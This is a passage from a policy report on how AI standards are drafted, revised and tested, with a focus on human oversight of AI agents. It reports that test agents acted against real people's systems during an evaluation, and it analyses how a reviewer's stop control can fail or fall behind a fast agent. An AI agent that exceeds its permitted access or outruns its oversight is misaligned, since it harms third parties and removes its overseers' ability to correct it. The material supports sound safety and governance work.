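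The wait could be long. DIN took comments on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026, so its working group could not have finished dealing with the comments much before the end of the year. Groups whose drafts had not yet reached the enquiry stage would have to wait longer.

Meanwhile, the ISO and IEC committee on AI was planning amendments in late 2025 to add concepts from agentic AI to its terminology, and by February 2026 it had approved a new project on evaluating large language models. Europe keeps some say in this work through its national bodies. But if CEN and CENELEC later take up these subjects, they will probably start from the international texts, as they have with several other AI projects, and the basic choices will already have been made.

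A shorter pause with exceptions would have been better. The boards could have let each working group start one new project if new evidence showed a serious harm that none of the requested standards covered. This would have taken some expert time, but much less than reopening the whole programme.

### When company practice becomes the standard

Waiting for better evidence does not keep options open if companies settle the question in the meantime. Barkett and colleagues write that where no mature standard exists, "industry practice becomes the baseline".

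Protocols for AI agents are the clearest current case. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. By April 2025 its rivals OpenAI and Google had announced support for it. That month Google also released Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents send one another messages and tasks. Anthropic and Google later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, and no national standards body voted on either one.

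Arthur's model fits these protocols well. Each tool that supports MCP makes the protocol more useful to agent developers, and each agent that supports it gives toolmakers another reason to support it too. A rival protocol with better safety features would have to overcome that lead.

The early choices affected safety as well as convenience. The first version of MCP had no common method for a remote tool to check what an agent was authorised to do. A revision in March 2025 added one but left it optional. The versions published that year recommend, but do not require, that a person be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. A developer can therefore follow the protocol and still sell an agent whose tool use nobody can refuse. Requiring this safeguard later would break products that customers already run overnight without supervision.

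A formal committee probably would not have done better with the whole protocol. A European standard started in November 2024 and drafted at the average pace would be finished in mid-2027. The committee would have had to choose a message format before many people had used agents, while the companies could test theirs and revise it several times in the first year.

The companies' speed is less reassuring for oversight, because interrupting an agent burdens them, while failing to interrupt it may harm other people. Repeated use can also make a missing safeguard look acceptable. Barkett and colleagues recount that engineers had recorded damage to the space shuttle's seals before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. An agent that runs for a year without a refusal control and causes no visible disaster could give its developer the same false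 confidence.

For agents, a standards body could leave message formats such as MCP to the companies and require only that a named person be able to refuse any hard-to-undo action before an agent takes it. Developers could then replace MCP with something better, and the requirement would still apply.

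## How can a standard be revised after people rely on it?

Even a requirement as simple as a refusal control may need correcting once auditors have used it for a year. Standards bodies and, in Europe, the Commission have several ways to do this:

| Tool | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigendum | Corrects a mistake made in drafting or printing | Cannot add a requirement |
| Amendment | Changes or adds technical content | Needs comments and votes; users must read two documents together |
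| Periodic review | Asks members whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the text | Changes nothing by itself |
| New edition | Replaces the whole text, usually with a transition period | Companies retrain staff and renew certificates |
| Restricted citation | Withholds the presumption of conformity from named clauses | Some companies lose the right to assess themselves |
| Formal objection | Lets a government or the European Parliament challenge a harmonised standard | Leaves companies unsure while the Commission decides |
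| Withdrawal | Ends the standard or its citation | Companies have to show compliance in another way |

A corrigendum could fix an editor's mistake, such as typing "should" where the committee had agreed on "shall". Giving the official in the benefits office a release button that the committee never discussed would instead require an amendment, which ISO and IEC put through much the same comments and votes as a new standard. They allow only two separate modifications to an edition, and a third change requires a new edition so that users don't have to piece the requirements together from four documents.

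ISO members review each standard at least every five years. A five-year cycle would put the review of the European risk management standard, due in March 2027, in 2032. JTC 21 may start earlier, and under the October 2025 shortcut it must start the next version immediately if it leaves enquiry comments unresolved. But if that version takes as long to draft, submit and cite as the average harmonised standard, it would not gain legal effect until mid-2031.

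Companies then need time to switch. Those certified to ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, had three years to move to the 2022 edition. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that the European Commission gave medical device makers five years to adapt to a new standard on symbols. A long transition makes sense when a company has to reprint thousands of labels and the old ones do little harm, but it is harder to defend when it leaves tenants exposed to a known fault.

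A formal objection can be quicker than a revision because it doesn't require a new text. In 2015, after a member state objected, the European Commission withdrew the presumption of conformity from the driver-visibility clause of EN 474-1, a standard for earth-moving machinery. The rest of the standard kept its legal effect.

### How Wi-Fi replaced its broken encryption

The first Wi-Fi standard, which IEEE published in 1997, included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). For each packet of data, WEP combined a secret key with a 24-bit number to produce a stream of random-looking bits, *K*. It then combined *K* with the message, *P*, using exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that cancels out when applied twice. If two packets used the same 24-bit number, they also used the same *K*, and an eavesdropper could remove it:

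(*P*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

Anyone who knew or guessed one message could then read the other. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, and if a device picks them at random, a repeat is more likely than not after about 4,800 packets. In August 2001 the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described a worse flaw that let an attacker recover the secret key.

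IEEE was already working on 802.11i, a replacement for WEP, but its strongest encryption needed more computing power than many existing devices had. In October 2002 the Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade association that certifies devices, announced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), based on parts of the unfinished draft. WPA changed the key for every packet but kept WEP's underlying cipher, so many manufacturers could add it to old devices with a software update.

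IEEE approved 802.11i in June 2004, 34 months after the key-recovery attack. The Alliance required the new method in all newly certified devices from March 2006. Neither step removed the equipment already in shops and offices. In 2005, intruders got into the network of the US retailer TJX through a store's Wi-Fi, which still used WEP, and went on to steal the details of at least 45 million payment cards. The payment card industry used its contracts with merchants to force them to stop using WEP by June 2010.

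The stopgap worked because its designers accepted the limits of old hardware. An AI supplier that runs its model on its own servers is in a better position because it can update every customer's system overnight. But it can't do this for copies that customers run themselves, and the benefits official would still need training to use a new button.

### Citing a standard without its weak clauses

The Commission used restricted citation for EN 18031, a set of three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment. They cover devices connected to the internet, devices that process personal data (including toys and baby monitors), and devices that handle money. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) gives the three a presumption of conformity, with these exceptions:

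| Clauses | Standards affected | Problem | How a manufacturer can keep the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2 | All three | A user may choose not to set or use a password | Require a password |
| 6.1.3 to 6.1.6 | Personal data | Some permitted access controls for toys and childcare devices may not work with parental control | Ensure that a parent or guardian has control |
| 6.3.2.4 | Money | None of the listed methods for secure updates is sufficient alone | Not possible |

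The decision also excludes the sections headed "rationale" and "guidance", because they contain no specifications.

The exceptions affect manufacturers differently. Under the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, a company can still assess its own product if it avoids the weak password and parental-control options. An outside body must assess any product that falls under the clause on secure updates for financial devices, whatever its design. When the Commission issued the guidance, 24 bodies were competent to do these assessments.

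The decision appeared in January 2025, six months before the duties began on 1 August. Until then, according to Adam Leon Smith, nearly all manufacturers had been planning for expensive outside assessments. Refusing to cite the standards would have left them facing those assessments, while citing the standards in full would have let a company sell a device without a password and presume that it was secure.

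A redraft of EN 18031 would probably have come too late to matter. At the average drafting pace, a corrected edition begun in January 2025 would be ready in early 2028. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026), the duties that the standard supports end on 11 December 2027, when a broader cybersecurity law replaces them.

The Commission could repair an AI standard in the same way. If JTC 21 published an oversight standard that did not require a release button, the Commission could cite the standard but withhold the presumption of conformity from any system whose overseer cannot hold a decision before it takes effect. This might take months, whereas a second edition could take until 2031.

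But restrictions work well only when the Commission can describe the missing safeguard in a sentence. It could tell manufacturers to require a password, but it did not specify a sufficient update method. The restriction also appears in the Official Journal, not in the standard, so a small firm that reads only the standard could still build the excluded option.

### A decade on cement

Smith's other example of delay is the long revision of the cement standard EN 197-1, whose current version dates from 2011. Since then, manufacturers have developed cements with less clinker, the ingredient responsible for most of the industry's carbon emissions, and some of these cements are not among the types the standard lists.

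CEN published a separate standard for some of these cements, EN 197-5, in 2021. The standard was outside the harmonised system, so following it did not by itself entitle a manufacturer to the CE mark. Smith says the industry had to pursue other approaches.

The legal status of the text seems to have mattered more than committees' inability to keep up, since cement technology changes slowly. The *James Elliott* judgment of 2016 concerned a standard for another building material, and in the following years the Commission checked construction standards more strictly and cited very few. Each change to a harmonised standard can alter what the law accepts, so officials have good reason to examine it closely. An AI committee that expects to fix its first edition soon after publication will face the same checks again.

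### Adding generative AI and agents

ISO and IEC published two basic AI documents in mid-2022: ISO/IEC 22989, which defines concepts and terms, and ISO/IEC 23053, which describes systems that use machine learning. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The joint ISO/IEC committee then drafted an amendment to each document to cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or images.

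NIST extended its AI Risk Management Framework to cover generative AI without changing the framework itself. The framework, published in January 2023, is organised around four general functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024, NIST added a companion document, called a profile, that applies those functions to generative AI. The profile describes 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions.

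| Text | Technology | Time from release to revised text |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 20 months |
| ISO/IEC amendments on generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | More than two years; still drafts at the end of 2024 |
| ISO/IEC amendments on agentic AI | AutoGPT, an early AI agent, March 2023 | More than two and a half years; still a "new project to come" in November 2025, according to ETUC |

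If the agentic AI project had started in November 2025 and taken only 18 months, its text would appear in May 2027, more than four years after AutoGPT. Until a shared definition exists, drafters of other standards have to write their own or avoid the subject.

NIST was faster partly because it did not need agreement from national delegations, and partly because a presidential order of October 2023 gave it 270 days to write the profile. China's government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework moved faster still. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists two versions, from September 2024 and September 2025.

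The drawback is that a government can remove material just as quickly. The next US president revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and that July the administration told NIST in its AI plan to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. No single government could order such a change to an ISO standard.

Neither route had closed the gap on agents by 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked areas for work on AI security by consulting more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. A risk management framework for agents came tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the rankings came from the experts consulted.

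### Building revision into the text

NIST could add its profile quickly because the framework's main functions did not depend on any one technology. A standards committee can likewise put lasting duties in the main text and the details likely to change in an annex. For human oversight, the main text would require that the overseer have the power to stop a decision, and the annex would set out how an auditor tests that power in a benefits system, a hiring system or an agent.

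NIST published FIPS 140-2, the US government's security standard for cryptographic products, in 2001 and did not replace it until 2019. In between, it repeatedly updated the annexes that listed approved encryption methods and random number generators, but left the main text almost unchanged.

However, a list that is easy to change also gets less scrutiny. Dual_EC_DRBG, the generator with the suspected back door, was on one of NIST's lists of approved methods. A committee that put its measure of fairness in an annex could likewise change whose risk counts with little public debate. A standard should therefore keep the choice between fairness measures in its main text and put test procedures in an annex.

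In Europe, replacing only an annex would shorten the drafting but not the wait between adoption and citation, which averages 1.2 years for harmonised standards. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so a new annex would normally need a new citation before it gave a presumption of conformity.

Drafters must also choose between dated and undated references to other standards. A dated reference, such as "ISO 9001:2015", points to one edition, while an undated reference, such as "ISO 9001", means the latest edition. If a hospital had signed a contract in 2003 for wireless equipment with the encryption in the IEEE standard, a dated reference would have allowed the supplier to keep delivering WEP for years. The supplier's obligations under an undated reference would have changed in June 2004, possibly while its warehouse was full of devices that could not run the new method.

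Undated references are a bigger problem when a standard has legal force, because a private committee could change what the law accepts after officials have checked it. The Commission therefore generally expects dated references in harmonised standards. A reasonable compromise is to use dated references for requirements and undated ones for background reading.

Expiry dates force a committee to review a text. ISO uses them for its publicly available specifications, which meet urgent needs and require less consensus than a full standard. Each specification lasts three years, and members can extend it once, for up to three more. After that, ISO must turn it into another type of publication or withdraw it.

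EU lawmakers have applied the same idea to common specifications. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) describes a political deal of 9 June 2026 that lets the Commission write these specifications under a group of product laws. The Commission may skip asking the standards bodies first only as a last resort, and it must then report which other measures failed. The power lasts 48 months.

When the expiring text is the only source of a duty, an expiry date can reward people who never wanted the rule, because they only have to stall until it lapses. If the citation of an AI standard expired, however, the AI Act's duties would remain. Companies would still have to meet those duties but would lose the presumption of conformity, so they would have a strong reason to help finish the next edition.

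Committees can also tie a revision to an event instead of a date, as aviation regulators do after accidents. Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if a sensor fault pushed the nose down. The agency acted quickly but with an incomplete understanding of the fault. Its directive left Boeing's software in place, and a second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

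Other triggers depend on what an AI system can do. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. These duties apply without a committee vote on each model. But the amount of computation is only a rough proxy for capability, because a developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model below the threshold. Testing for the capability directly would be more accurate, though the developer often runs the test and has an interest in the result.

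Automatic changes would also leave companies unsure which rules will apply next month. It would be safer for a trigger to start a review with a fixed deadline and prompt an interim warning. NIST did this informally with Dual_EC_DRBG, issuing a warning 21 months before the revised standard. For AI, someone other than the developer should decide whether the trigger has occurred.

### The proposed new rules for European standards

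The regulation the Commission proposed in October 2026 would make some of these methods part of EU law. According to EUbusiness, interim documents could support a claim of conformity while the full standard is in progress, much as WPA protected Wi-Fi users before 802.11i was ready. The Commission could also use specifications from outside the official European bodies more, and other standards organisations could contribute technical work on urgent or specialised subjects.

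The proposal would also set clearer deadlines for requested standards, make standards developed under EU law free to access, and add transparency duties. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists a chief standardisation officer and a centre of excellence among the additions. Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, puts the expected savings for businesses at €300 million a year.

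Most of these measures would speed up first editions, but Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants a simpler way to revise existing harmonised standards and a smoother process for formal objections. It opposes penalties for delays in drafting.

The *SBS Position Paper on the Evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2024), from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, calls the existing regulation "still fit for purpose" and asks for better implementation instead of a new regulation. The group has since responded to the proposed new regulation in a joint statement with SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation. The statement, in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), supports the aim of modernising the system and welcomes the idea of citing technical specifications, which could give small firms a presumption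 of conformity sooner.

Groups representing small firms have three main objections to the proposed EU standardisation regulation. The proposal seems to limit the role of their representatives to standards that the EU has requested. Free access to standards will cost money, and the groups fear this could come out of the funding for their experts. And if the Commission relies too readily on common specifications or newly designated standards organisations, companies could face more fragmented rules. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, repeats the groups' call for stronger representation.

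The first objection matters for AI because the Commission did not request the ISO/IEC amendments on agents. If the small firms have read the proposal correctly, their representatives could lose support for taking part in work on those amendments.

Outside the small-firm lobby, the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications* also warned that extending common specifications to more laws before the wider reform could create fragmentation and uncertainty. But a strict last-resort rule would reduce the pressure on a deadlocked committee to agree on a correction, because the Commission would be less likely to write its own.

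Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, which Sweden's government sent out for comment on 6 November (Regeringskansliet, *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering*, 2026). The first AI standards due in 2027 will therefore probably go through under the current rules, and any new rules are more likely to help with their second editions.

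## How can drafters find a standard's failures before deployment?

A committee can catch many of a standard's failures while drafting the first edition. Its members can map who controls the system, look for loopholes, test the draft on real products, study past incidents and act out a crisis. Safety engineers have used methods like these on aircraft and cars for decades, but there is much less evidence that they improve standards for AI.

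### Analysing people and machines together

Engineers have searched designs for hazards since the 1940s, at first by asking how each part could fail. Fault tree analysis, for example, starts with an accident and works back to the broken parts that could cause it. It would find little wrong in the benefits office because no part there is broken.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It issues commands and receives feedback, and an accident can follow from a bad command or missing feedback even if nothing breaks. The analysis has four steps:

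1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. They also decide which parts of the system the designers can change.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who can command whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, they ask when giving it, or failing to give it, would create a hazard.
4. They work out what could cause each of these unsafe commands and write requirements to prevent it.

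Take a clause that says "a competent person shall be able to stop the system", and apply it to an AI agent that cleans up a company's customer records. The loss is a record that nobody can restore. The command is the reviewer's order to stop, which can go wrong in four ways:

| Stop command | What happens | What the clause should add |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent deletes the wrong accounts, but the reviewer sees only a daily total and has no reason to stop it | Show the reviewer each deletion |
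| Wrong | The reviewer stops the agent halfway through moving a record, which then exists in neither database | Stopping must leave the data intact |
| Late | The reviewer finds the deletion hours afterwards | Hold deletions until someone approves them |
| Ended too soon | A scheduled restart brings the agent back before anyone has fixed the fault | Only an authorised person may restart it |

The stop could come hours late. Suppose the agent takes 600 actions an hour and the reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. The reviewer can then check only 120 an hour, or 20%. If the agent doesn't wait for the reviewer, who checks the actions in order, the reviewer will reach the last action of the first hour four hours after the agent took it. The company still complies with the clause if the reviewer is competent and the stop button works.

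Making the agent wait for approval before every action would cut its speed by 80%, and the company would be tempted to switch the check off. But if only one action in ten can't be undone, checking just those would take half of the reviewer's time. A better clause would say: "The system shall hold any action that cannot be undone until an authorised person approves it, and the provider shall show that reviewers can keep up at the system's highest speed." An auditor could check this by timing the reviewers and examining the agent's logs.

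In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, modelled on developers' public documents and on legislation. One hazard they found was a shutdown order that arrives after the harm, which might happen because the approval procedure takes too long or the warning sits in a queue. They also questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast an agent acts. The agent in the example above would take 300 more actions in that time.

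Their second method, which looks for gaps in early plans, produced about 50 findings. The public documents named nobody responsible for updating access policies, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the AI, or reporting incidents. They also let someone widen deployment before an audit without giving anyone the power to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these duties internally, but outsiders can't check. A standards committee could look for the same gaps in its own draft by listing every "shall" and asking who has to act, how that person will know when to, and who can reverse the decision.

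The third method is to ask how controls that work at first can weaken through ordinary use. Exceptions pile up, and the work to review grows faster than the number of reviewers. A model upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation. A single audit before launch would miss these changes, so an oversight clause should also require a new check after each model upgrade.

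STPA seems to work for quite different kinds of AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system and image generators for storyboards. The basic steps carried over, although the analysts had to adapt them for models whose workings are hard to inspect or whose outputs are hard to classify as safe or unsafe. A loss in STPA can be anything that stakeholders value, so the method can cover unfair treatment as well as injury.

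It can also take a lot of work. The insulin study involved monthly meetings with researchers for eight months. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), whose running example is a municipality wrongly denying benefits, asked participants only to map the system and left the rest of the analysis for later. That division of labour would suit a standards committee. A tenants' association may not know how to do a hazard analysis, but it can point out that the map has no line from the tenant back to the official.

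The results depend on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different maps and find different hazards. They did not rank their findings because they had no data on how often each problem occurs, so a committee would get a long list without knowing where to start. Their work shows that the method can find plausible gaps in documents, but not that the gaps cause harm or that a committee using the method would write a better standard.

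### Reading a draft for what it permits

A draft can also fail by allowing more than its writers intended. One way to check for this is affordance analysis, named after the psychological term for what an object lets people do. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) applies it to OpenAI's April 2025 policy for managing severe risks from its models.

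They compared the risks in the policy with the 24 categories in an MIT risk database. They then labelled passages by their effect on three decision-makers: the chief executive, an internal safety advisory group and the board's safety committee. A passage might demand or refuse something, which leaves no way around it, or request, encourage or discourage something, which leaves a way around it. It might also allow something.

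Coggins and colleagues found that the policy prioritized evaluating risks in only three of the 24 categories. Its advisory group could recommend safeguards, but the chief executive could reject them or decide without the group. The board could reverse the chief executive's decisions but did not have to review them beforehand. OpenAI could also adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model, provided it met several conditions, including announcing the change and staying more protective than the competitor.

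Some of Coggins and colleagues' other conclusions are weaker. They read the policy's removal of the "low" and "medium" risk levels as encouraging OpenAI to deploy medium-risk models, but "allowing" would be more accurate. They also argue that the policy demands nothing partly because it is only a PDF file, but a strictly worded standard would also be only a PDF file. Finally, they cite a May 2024 announcement to describe the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, but he left the committee that September.

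The study covers one version of one company's policy and did not systematically examine how law or competition affects the company's behavior. But its finding about the chief executive's power comes directly from the policy's text, so anyone can check it.

Standards committees could test their drafts the same way. The radio equipment standards that the Commission cited with restrictions let users choose not to set a password. A drafter who had asked who could avoid the password requirement and still comply would probably have noticed this problem before publication.

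One committee member could play a supplier who wants to spend as little as possible. To comply with "a competent person shall be able to stop the system", this supplier might appoint the night guard, provide an hour of training and put the stop button in a locked office. The committee would then have to define "competent" and "able", but it should leave some discretion because a hospital and a benefits office need different kinds of reviewer. The committee can't learn from reading the text how many suppliers would really behave like this.

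### Trying out a draft

A clause can pass both kinds of analysis and still be impossible to implement or audit. A committee can check this by asking a few developers to implement the draft, auditors to assess the results and a regulator to say whether it would accept the evidence. This trial could take place in the regulatory sandboxes that the AI Act requires national authorities to set up, where companies develop and test AI systems under supervision.

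Two auditors should assess each system separately, and the committee should compare their verdicts. Raw agreement can be misleading. If each auditor passes 80% of systems at random, they will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. For auditors who agree on 70% of systems, kappa is:

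(0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these auditors agree about as often as they would by guessing. The clause needs rewriting, even if everyone on the committee thinks it is clear.

Human oversight is harder to test because serious mistakes may be rare. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, who almost never see a real bomb, so some scanners add fake weapons to the X-ray images. A trial of the customer records agent could likewise plant 100 fake harmful deletions over a few weeks and count how many the reviewer stops. The result might be too favourable if the reviewer knows about the test and pays more attention than usual.

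The best evidence that trials improve standards comes from TLS 1.3, an internet standard for encrypting web traffic. While the IETF was drafting it, browser makers tried out the drafts on real connections, some of which failed because older network equipment mishandled the new format. The working group changed the protocol to look more like the previous version, and published it in August 2018. Researchers had also analysed a draft mathematically and found that one proposed feature would let an attacker impersonate a user. The group fixed that before publication too.

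A looser precedent comes from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which in 2019 invited organisations to try out its checklist for trustworthy AI. More than 350 stakeholders took part, and the group published a revised checklist in July 2020. But the checklist was voluntary, so companies had little to gain by calling a useful question unworkable. They would have more reason to do so with a harmonised standard.

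Most committees ask for comments instead. NIST (2026) reports that it received more than 1,400 comments on the draft profile on cybersecurity and AI it released in December 2025, and that it held a workshop. Participants asked for practical guidance that builds on existing security practices. Their concerns included the profile's stability over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"*). Drafters can learn from such comments what readers notice, but a reader is unlikely to notice that two auditors would disagree.

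A trial need not delay a European standard by much. Developers could try the draft during the public enquiry, which already takes 12 weeks, but under the October 2025 shortcut JTC 21 would have to leave any technical fixes for the next version. Running the trial before the enquiry, as soon as the main requirements are stable, would be better.

### Learning from incidents and near misses

Trials with willing companies will miss some situations that occur in ordinary use. Incident reports can reveal some of these, and reports of near misses are especially useful because near misses are more common than serious harm. If an agent took 600 actions an hour around the clock, causing serious harm once in a million actions and having a near miss once in 10,000, it would cause serious harm about once every 69 days but have a near miss more than once a day.

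The aviation industry learned to share reports of near misses after a fatal crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told TWA's. After the crash, regulators clarified when pilots may descend, and in 1976 NASA began running a confidential system for reporting near misses.

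Incident reports have also changed published product standards. From the 1990s, hospitals reported deaths and injuries after staff connected tubes wrongly and, for example, pumped liquid food into a vein. Many devices used the same connector, so the wrong tube fitted. In response, ISO published general requirements for safer connectors in 2010 and a separate design for feeding tubes in 2016, many years after the first deaths.

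ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 25870, which will specify what information an AI incident report should contain. According to Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the working draft has 36 data elements, including ones on the incident, the AI system and the analysis of what happened. It builds on an OECD framework with 29 elements. The draft's definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm but didn't.

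Garris, the project editor, gives a target date of 19 October 2027, about six weeks before the AI Act's first high-risk duties begin. The project started in July 2025. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* still lists it at an early stage, with a working group draft but no committee draft.

The standard deliberately leaves out who must report an incident, to whom, and when. The British standards body's page on the original proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, says countries should be free to set their own rules. That makes international agreement easier, but nobody would have to submit the agreed form unless a law or contract required it. The proposal also says a report would not prove that the AI system caused the incident.

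Drafters also need to see the reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to government from an ongoing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A regulator may keep formal reports confidential, so a standards committee could be the last to learn that one of its clauses has failed. In the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues, sharing information and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

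NIST's *AI Incident Management* describes two planned projects on what should happen after an incident, one covering attacks against AI systems and the other covering misuse and malfunctions that harm national security or public safety.

An organisation that controls its own rules can learn much faster than a committee. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents had acted against real people's systems during a cybersecurity test. It paused its riskiest tests, and by 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The institute published these changes to help others doing similar work, and a standards committee could use them as a starting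 point.

### Acting out a failure

Drafters can also run a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that a plan has already failed and work backwards to explain why. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring organisations to do this before deployment. They also warn that an organisation can follow every safety procedure and still have a disaster. A committee should therefore start its pre-mortem by assuming that the company complied with every clause of the standard.

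This approach has some experimental support. In 1989 the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people give more reasons for an event when they believe it has definitely happened than when they think it only might. But they did not test whether a longer list of reasons prevents more accidents.

A tabletop exercise adds time pressure and assigns roles. For the benefits office, the organiser might announce that the system stopped 400 payments at midnight because of a faulty data file. One participant plays the official, another plays the supplier's help desk, and a third plays a tenant whose rent is due at noon. Within minutes, the participants would run into the ten-day wait to release a payment. The exercise doesn't require a working AI system, so a committee could run it as soon as it has a draft clause.

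The UK government's 2016 pandemic exercise, Cygnus, shows two ways such exercises can go wrong. The exercise revealed that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic, and its report made 22 recommendations. By June 2020, a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had fully carried out only eight. The organisers had also simulated an influenza pandemic, so they gave little attention to measures such as mass testing that mattered for a coronavirus.

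A committee can deal with the first problem by naming someone to answer each finding before the next vote. Varied scenarios help with the second, but few organisations seem to have a good supply of them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems. They add that existing AI risk management standards mainly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. A committee that copies its scenarios from those standards may therefore leave out general-purpose agents.

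### How road-vehicle standards came to cover harm without a fault

Carmakers have had to correct a safety standard that overlooked a class of failures. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit that locks the brakes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where that harm could occur, and whether the driver could prevent it. Hazards with higher ratings must meet stricter requirements.

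Once driver-assistance systems became common, a car could cause a crash with every part working. A working camera may still fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. They also faulted the driver's reliance on the automation and a design that let him stop paying attention for long periods.

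ISO's experts had begun working on this problem before the crash. They considered covering it in the second edition of ISO 26262 but gave it a separate document, ISO 21448, which addresses harm from the limits of a system's design and from foreseeable misuse. It first appeared in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, aimed mainly at driver assistance. The full standard, published in 2022, covers every level of automation.

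ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are dangerous. Engineers reduce the known dangers by changing the design or limiting where the car may drive. To find unknown dangers, they run simulations and test drives and try unusual combinations of conditions. They can never show that none remain, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

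The same approach would work for the oversight of AI agents. One known danger is that a reviewer falls behind at 600 actions an hour, and the provider can respond by holding irreversible actions. A trial or a near miss might uncover other dangers. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports similar advice from a panel of vehicle and robotics experts. The panel considered it impossible to list every scenario in advance, and recommended keeping established hazard analysis but extending it to cover training data, uncertain outputs and performance that changes over time.

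The method used in the road-vehicle precedent is encouraging, but the timing is less so, because the specification that filled the gap came more than seven years after the first edition of ISO 26262.

ISO and IEC are also adapting functional safety, the branch of engineering behind ISO 26262, to AI in general. ISO's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three cases: AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A newer series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the same cases, and its first part contains requirements. According to DIN's project entry, people should use it with the existing functional safety standards. BSI says it includes details specific to machine learning and covers how security threats can affect safety.

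Conventional safety functions are the most useful of these for overseeing agents. A machine tool can have a simple switch that cuts the power when someone opens the guard, however complicated its control software is. Similarly, a short program could block the customer records agent from deleting anything without a valid approval. Engineers can analyse that program line by line, which they can't do with the model. But the program won't help if the person giving the approvals has to review 600 requests an hour.

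### Unknown failures and tests that models recognise

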